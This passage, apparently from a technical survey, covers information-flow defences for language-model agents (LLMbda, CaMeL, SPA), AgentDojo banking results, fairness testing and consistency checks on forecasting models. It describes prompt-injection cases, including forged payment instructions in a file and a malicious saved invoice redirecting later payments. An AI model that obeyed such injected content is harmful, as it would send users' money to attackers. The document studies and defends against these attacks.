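The proof uses a second, imaginary way of running the program, which skips a step and inserts a dummy value as soon as the step's label shows that the observer may not see it. This version never uses the hidden data, so it gives the same probabilities for both starting points. Skipping a step can't prevent a run from finishing, so its probability for each visible result is at least as large as the real program's in both rows. These probabilities add up to at most 100 percent.

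The table compares the three systems.

| System | What its designers prove | What the guarantee leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | no soundness theorem | – |
| FIDES | explicit secrecy for its planning loop, assuming the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt | what the choice of steps reveals |
| LLMbda | probabilistic noninterference for every program in its language | what an unfinished run reveals |

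### What the Lean proof covers

Garby and colleagues wrote the language's definition, its interpreter and the proofs in Lean, which checks every step of a proof by computer. They also proved that the interpreter gives each result with the probability that the definition assigns to it. The theorems therefore apply to the program that calls the language model, rather than to a separate mathematical description that the program might not match.

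The proof does not cover the code that sends a prompt over the internet and returns the reply. The proof treats this code as an unknown function from conversations to replies. The theorem about the interpreter also assumes that each reply is drawn at random, with probabilities that depend only on the conversation. A service that remembered earlier users' conversations would not fit this assumption.

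The guarantee also depends on correct labels and policies. If a developer wrongly marks a web page as trusted, the interpreter treats it as trusted. The experiments described below simulated the tools inside LLMbda, and Garby and colleagues acknowledge that a better model would cover interactions with real external tools.

The noninterference theorem holds even for a malicious model, as long as the program allows no exceptions to the labels. But it doesn't cover errors that are independent of secret or untrusted data, so it doesn't guarantee that the model does what the user wants. A constant network satisfies noninterference, and so does an agent that always pays the wrong person, whatever its emails contain.

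### What endorsement gives up

Many ordinary requests require an agent to act on untrusted data. If a user asks it to pay an invoice that arrived by email, for instance, strict integrity would block the payment because the account number can come only from the email.

LLMbda handles such cases with an instruction called "endorse", which marks an untrusted value as trusted. In one example, an agent sorts an email into one of a few fixed categories and uses the category as the subject of its reply. The program endorses a value only if it is one of those categories. With eight categories, the sender can influence the subject by at most three bits and can't insert text of their own.

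The instruction doesn't enforce such a limit by itself. A program can also endorse a whole email, which lets whoever wrote it influence any action that uses it. The integrity guarantee no longer covers the endorsed data, but Garby and colleagues prove that the confidentiality guarantee still holds, however the program uses endorsement and whatever untrusted inputs an attacker chooses. An attacker might therefore redirect a payment, but endorsement can't turn a secret into public data. Unlike an untracked exception, every endorsement is visible to reviewers in the code.

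### Results on banking tasks

To test the language, Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori. It first writes and corrects its program in a simulated environment, where all the data are trusted, and then runs the finished program on the real data. This way, its mistakes don't bring untrusted error messages into the planner's conversation. Randori may include endorsements in the program, but it must choose them before it sees any real data.

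They tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks, which combine 16 user requests with nine attacks. With three models and three repetitions, this gave 1,296 runs under attack. Two attacks succeeded, both with GPT-5.2. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The labels can't distinguish a genuine payment instruction from a forged one in the same file. Without endorsement, Randori blocks this attack, but it can't carry out the genuine request either.

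The next table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack, followed by the share completed under attack, for the two models that Garby and colleagues also ran with CaMeL.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0%, 65.0% | 64.6%, 59.5% |
| Randori without endorsement | – | 54.2%, 56.2% |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 66.7%, 71.1% | 70.8%, 72.2% |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5%, 30.0% | 37.5%, 41.5% |

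Policy checks roughly halved the share of tasks that CaMeL completed. Randori, which always enforces its policies, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks. Because there were only 16 different requests, the figures without an attack are uncertain by around 20 percentage points either way.

Randori also has an advantage in this comparison because it implements only some of CaMeL's policies and can endorse data. Without endorsement, its lead over CaMeL with checks on MiMo-v2.5 shrinks from 27 to 17 percentage points when there is no attack, which is within the margin of error. Part of Randori's lead therefore comes from permitting more flows, and the experiment can't show how much comes from better tracking.

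The security results provide little evidence about the checks themselves. In about two thirds of the combinations of request and attack, the attacker needs a tool that the agent's program would never call for that request, so planning before reading untrusted data is enough to stop the attack. Even with its policy checks turned off, CaMeL resisted 617 of the 622 attacks in the runs that finished, and with the checks on it resisted all of them. The theorem is stronger evidence than these counts because it also covers attacks that nobody has tried, as long as the program endorses nothing and the labels and policies are correct.

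### Checking the whole plan in advance

Two other approaches from 2026 check an agent's program before it runs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) requires the model to write its programs in Haskell, a language with strict types. In one example, an agent compiles a bibliography whose entries must all come from a particular database. Only the function that queries the database can create a value of the type "trusted entry", and only such values can go into the file, so the type checker rejects any program that invents an entry. The code around the agent is also in Haskell, so the guarantee covers retries. For secrets, Zhou and colleagues reuse an existing Haskell library for information-flow control.

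*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) focuses on agents that remember earlier requests. A malicious invoice that an agent saves on Monday could redirect a payment on Tuesday. SPA stores each result with its label and shows the planner only a description of the result. The planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and SPA checks every flow in it, including those that depend on branches. If the plan fails, SPA doesn't tell the planner why or let it try again, so no feedback can leak through a retry loop.

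Under the attack they tested, no injections succeeded on AgentDojo, and 0.2 percent succeeded on a version in which tasks depend on earlier requests. But when there was no attack, turning on the flow checks reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53 to 29 percent, mainly because many plans used untrusted tool results in actions that required trusted data. Zhou and colleagues' Haskell agent had a similar problem. Garby and colleagues report that it completed 15 of 21 tasks in a simulated Slack workspace without policies and 8 with them, compared with 7 for CaMeL with its policies on. Zhou and colleagues suggest asking the user to approve such flows, which is also a form of endorsement.

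## Searching for violating pairs by testing and monitoring

Information-flow control puts the guarantee in the software around a language model because no current verifier can handle the model itself. But many requirements concern the model's own answers, and other networks are also too large for the methods in the earlier sections. In these cases, people can still search for violations. A single violating pair refutes the requirement, and anyone who can run the model can check the pair with two evaluations and no access to the weights.

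Checking a pair of inputs for a violation doesn't require knowing the right answer for either one. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that forecasts football results. If the model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives less, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong whatever happens in the tournament, though the check doesn't reveal which one.

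### From random pairs to guided search

The simplest search picks inputs at random. For the loan network, a tester can draw an income between 0 and 1, run the network with s = 0 and s = 1, and compare the decisions. The decisions differ for a quarter of all incomes, so ten tests fail to find a violating pair only about 6 percent of the time. In the variant from the previous section where s has a weight of 0.0001 on both hidden neurons, the decisions differ only for incomes between 0.6499 and 0.65, so random testing needs about 10,000 tests on average to find a violating pair.

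*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) describes how fairness testing has moved from random to guided search. Themis, from 2017, samples inputs at random, changes the protected attribute and measures how often the decision changes. Aequitas, from 2018, first searches the whole domain at random, then searches near the violations it has found, because others are often close by. Later tools, such as ADF and EIDIG, follow the network's gradients towards inputs where changing the attribute is likely to change the decision. They can get stuck where the gradient is almost zero or where no small step improves the result.

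### Following paths through two copies

Huang and colleagues' own tool, PyFair, uses a constraint solver instead of gradients. It builds a product network whose two copies share all unprotected inputs, and explores it by concolic testing. This technique runs a program on concrete values while also recording, as formulas, the conditions that determined its path. On the loan network, the search could go like this:

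1. Run both copies on a starting input, say an income of 0.6 with s = 0 and s′ = 1. Both scores are 0.1, so the lender refuses both applicants.
2. Record the conditions behind this path. Both h1 and h1′ are on because x > 0.5, h2 is off because x ≤ 0.9, h2′ is off because x ≤ 0.7, and both decisions are refusals because x < 0.65.
3. Reverse one condition, keep the ones before it, and ask the solver for an input that fits. Reversing the condition on h2′ gives an income between 0.7 and 0.9, such as 0.72. The scores are now 0.22 and 0.18, so both applicants get the loan.
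4. Record the new path's conditions and repeat. On this path the second score is 0.9 − x, so reversing the second decision requires x > 0.75. The solver returns an income such as 0.8, which gives a violating pair.

If the tool runs out of conditions to reverse without finding a violating pair, it has covered every path and the network is fair. This is a proof only if the solver's formulas describe the network and the permitted inputs exactly.

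Huang and colleagues tested PyFair on the same 25 small networks that had been used to test the exhaustive verifier Fairify. They also ran a simpler search with PyCT, the concolic tester on which PyFair is built. PyCT fixes one person's unprotected features and looks for a protected value that changes the decision. The table gives the number of networks in which each tool found a violating pair.

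| Networks | Fairify | PyCT | PyFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Bank Marketing | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | not reported |
| German Credit | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Fairify and PyCT varied one protected attribute, while PyFair varied two or three at once. Fairify was also limited to 30 minutes per network, whereas PyCT's longest run took almost 17 hours, so the table doesn't show which method is faster. The tools complement each other. On one German Credit network, Fairify found a violating pair, but PyFair and PyCT found none, even though PyCT tried 1,500 people over more than 14 hours.

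PyFair was also useful for checking repairs. One Adult network changed its decision in 9.3 percent of random tests. Retraining on violations found by ADF or EIDIG reduced that rate to between 1.0 and 2.6 percent. PyFair still found a violating pair in each of the three retrained networks, although each search took 4 to 7 hours.

Path explosion limits this approach, because every activation pattern of the two copies can be a separate path. To test whether PyFair could prove fairness, Huang and colleagues set every weight on the age input to zero in the five German Credit networks. PyFair proved two fair, one in 40 seconds and the other just within the 30-minute limit, and timed out on the remaining three. After the first run, the two it proved fair had 20 and 22 conditions left to explore, while the three that timed out had between 102 and 248.

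These networks should be easy cases, because the weights make it clear that age has no effect. A verifier with difference variables would prove this immediately, but PyFair has to check the paths one by one because its formulas describe the two copies of the network separately.

### Consistency checks on strong models

Fluri and colleagues wanted to test models that may be better than any human judge. Their first subject was Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that combines a neural network with search and plays far better than any person. It rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Even a beginner knows that some pairs of positions must get the same rating. For example, rotating the board does not change a position's value when there are no pawns and castling is impossible. If a player has only one legal move, the positions before and after that move have the same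 value.

| Change that should not affect the rating | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.1 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging White and Black | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

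Large errors were rare but could decide a game. In one position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a move, but its next evaluation put Black's chance at zero after that move. Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A guided search again found more failures than a random one. With a stronger setting of the program, a genetic algorithm that repeatedly modifies the most promising positions raised the share of differences above 0.5 from 0.05 percent to between 0.2 and 0.5 percent.

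#### Forecasts and legal judgments in 2023

For forecasts, Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 with four rules:

- The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100 percent.
- Rewording a question must not change the answer.
- Some quantities can only move in one direction over time. For example, the number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest can't fall.
- Conditional probabilities must obey Bayes' rule.

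The third rule is a monotonicity requirement, with the year as the input. The test used 50 questions of this kind, each asked for five different years between 2025 and 2040. Each set of answers received a violation score from 0, for a perfectly monotone order, to 1, for a completely reversed one. The table gives the share of cases with a score above 0.2.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
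| Opposite events | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The threshold for monotonicity is lenient. Swapping the forecasts for two neighbouring years in an otherwise correctly ordered series gives a score of only 0.05, which is below the threshold. GPT-4's 16 percent therefore includes only series that were badly out of order.

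A language model can also contradict itself by chance, because it may answer the same question differently each time. Fluri and colleagues asked every question several times and took the median. They also repeated the rewording test without changing the wording, and concluded that randomness explained less than 20 percent of the large violations.

The legal test resembles the monotonicity checks on credit scores. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects from the COMPAS data, using each suspect's original criminal record and ten altered versions, each clearly better or worse than the original. For 78 suspects, or 5 percent, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. In a separate test, they had a smaller model predict whether a case involved a human rights violation. When they reworded the fact that this model weighted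 most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions changed.

#### Newer models

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the forecasting tests to ten rules and to models that reason before answering. They counted a conflict as a violation if it was at least as serious as giving an event a 50 percent chance and its opposite 60 percent. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini violated the rule on opposite events in 52 to 58 percent of cases. If one event implies another, the second must be at least as likely, and it violated this rule in 18 to 27 percent of cases.

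The same study found that forecasters with fewer violations also tended to be more accurate, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 for all rules combined. Counting violations is therefore useful for questions about the distant future, where nobody can measure accuracy yet. However, forcing a model to obey one rule didn't reliably make its forecasts more accurate or more consistent with the other rules. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster that answers 50 percent to everything perfectly obeys the rules on opposites and rewording.

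The evidence on later models is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested correctly understand mutually exclusive and nested events, and calls this ability largely mature. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found large conflicts in forecasts from GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, with web search. They took 1,587 questions from ForecastBench and had another model write related questions for each. The table shows their results converted to percentage points, with root mean squares in the first two rows and a plain average in the last. The final column shows the effect of a correction method described below.

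| Rule | Measure | GPT-5.1 forecaster | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite events | distance of the sum from 100% | 22 | 7 |
| Three or more exclusive outcomes | distance of the sum from 100% | 47 | 15 |
| Nested events | amount by which neighbours are in the wrong order | 1.9 | 0.3 |

The last row is a monotonicity check. A candidate who wins by at least 5 percent has also won by at least 1 percent, so the second event can't be less likely. The 1.9-point average counts correctly ordered neighbouring pairs as zero, so individual violations can be much larger. These figures measure the size of violations rather than their frequency, so they don't show whether GPT-5.1 is more consistent than o1-mini.

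The two findings from 2025 and 2026 can both be true. Yuan and colleagues put each question to the forecaster separately, so it couldn't compare its answers. A model that has learned that the probabilities of exclusive outcomes add up to 100 percent may still give answers that don't when it researches each outcome in a separate run. Chance also contributes to the violations, since averaging ten runs per question reduced violations of the nesting rule by 53 percent.

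Replacing the forecasts with the nearest set of numbers that obeys all the rules removes the conflicts easily, but it improved the accuracy score by only 2.8 percent. Yuan and colleagues instead trained a smaller language model to read the forecasts for a group of related questions, along with the reasoning behind them, and revise each one. This left some conflicts but improved the accuracy score by 9.3 percent. Without the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7 percent.

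### Monitoring decisions in use

Testing tools choose their own inputs, whereas a run-time monitor watches the decisions a system makes in use and raises an alarm when two of them conflict. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents such a monitor, Clemont, which stores every past decision and compares each new decision with the stored ones.

Suppose the lender considers two applicants similar if their incomes differ by at most 0.01, whatever their groups. On Monday the network approves an applicant with an income of 0.8 and s = 0. On Thursday it refuses one with an income of 0.805 and s = 1. The monitor finds Monday's applicant among the approved ones and reports the pair to a human reviewer.

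This is a nearest-neighbour search. For every new input, the monitor has to find all past inputs within a fixed distance that got a different decision. Comparing the new input with every stored one works well at first but gets slower as decisions accumulate. Clemont offers several faster methods:

- It can arrange past inputs in a search tree, which rules out whole regions at once. Rebuilding the tree after every decision would take too long, so the monitor keeps recent inputs in a separate list and rebuilds the tree periodically.
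- It can divide the input space into cells as wide as the permitted distance. When distance means the largest difference in any feature, two inputs in the same cell are always similar, so only inputs in neighbouring cells need an exact comparison.
- With the same distance, it can divide the features among several processors. Each one finds the past inputs that are close in its own features, and the monitor keeps those that appear in every list.

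With search trees, the monitor took 0.30 milliseconds per decision on German Credit, 0.49 on COMPAS and 1.21 on Adult, or roughly 800 to 3,300 decisions per second on an ordinary laptop. Comparing each input with all the earlier ones was even faster on these datasets, the largest of which has fewer than 50,000 people. Gupta and colleagues also ran the monitors on a stream of 10.5 million artificial decisions with 12 or 24 features. On that stream, the cell method was fastest when there were few features and the permitted distance was large.

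The monitor doesn't use the model's internals, so its speed doesn't depend on the number of neurons. Gupta and colleagues used it on image classifiers with more than 350 million parameters and on images of about 150,000 values each. Checking a decision took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds. Models trained for robustness or fairness generally caused fewer alarms than ordinary ones, but most still caused some.

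Like exact global robustness, this check counts harmless pairs as violations when a decision boundary separates them. Gupta and colleagues point out that boundaries don't matter if no inputs near them occur in use. But a busy lender will receive applications near the boundary, so it would need a confidence threshold or a human reviewer to pick out the harmless alarms.

A monitor also misses unfairness if no two similar applicants apply. For attribute-flip fairness, the lender can check each real applicant without waiting for a similar one by running the network once more with s changed. Comparing real decisions is still useful when the lender can't rerun the system, for example because a person made the decision.

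Monitoring can also require a lot of storage. A monitor for group fairness can keep a few running statistics and discard individual decisions, but a monitor for individual fairness has to keep every decision, since any past applicant could form a violating pair with a later one.

### What it means to find nothing

An alarm proves that the system violates the global requirement, whatever the system decides later. Gupta and colleagues also prove that a system can violate the requirement even if the monitor has raised no alarms. Likewise, tests that find no violation don't rule one out.

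Random tests that find no violation can still bound how common violations are, at a chosen confidence level. If a fraction p of all possible tests would reveal a violation, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n. Yuan and colleagues applied this formula after checking 50 groups of related questions of each type by hand and finding no errors. Solving (1 − p)^50 = 0.05 gives p = 5.82 percent, so they had 95 percent confidence that at most 5.82 percent of the groups were wrong. For larger samples with no errors, the 95 percent limit is about 3/n.

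Such a limit applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. For four of the Bank Marketing networks, Huang and colleagues randomly changed the ages of people in the dataset about 10,000 times per network, and no decision changed. By the formula, fewer than about 0.03 percent of such changes affect the decision. PyCT still found a violating pair for each of the four networks. A random test tries one age for each person, while a solver can search for an age that changes the decision. The solver might also choose an impossible age, as Huang and colleagues warn, unless its formulas exclude such inputs.

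A guided search that finds no violations doesn't support even this kind of limit, because its inputs aren't a random sample. We can infer little about how common violations are in the German Credit network from PyCT's 1,500 failed attempts.

Statistical methods can also estimate how serious violations are. Ahmadian and Torfah (2026), in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, replace "for all runs" with averages, minimums and maximums over runs, and estimate these by sampling. For an average of values between 0 and 1, about 18,400 random samples are enough to be within 0.01 of the true value with 95 percent confidence, however large the system is. The method could estimate the share of incomes at which the loan network's decision depends on the group. Maximums are harder, because the method must extrapolate from the largest sampled values and assume that rarer ones follow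 a regular pattern. Nesting one quantity inside another multiplies the number of samples needed. Estimating how easily an attacker could guess a password took between 17 and 37 million samples. Ahmadian and Torfah tested security examples rather than neural networks. In some cases where violations were rare, their tool reported that a requirement held, while an exact model checker showed that it didn't. Their guarantee allows this, since events rarer than the chosen error can go undetected.
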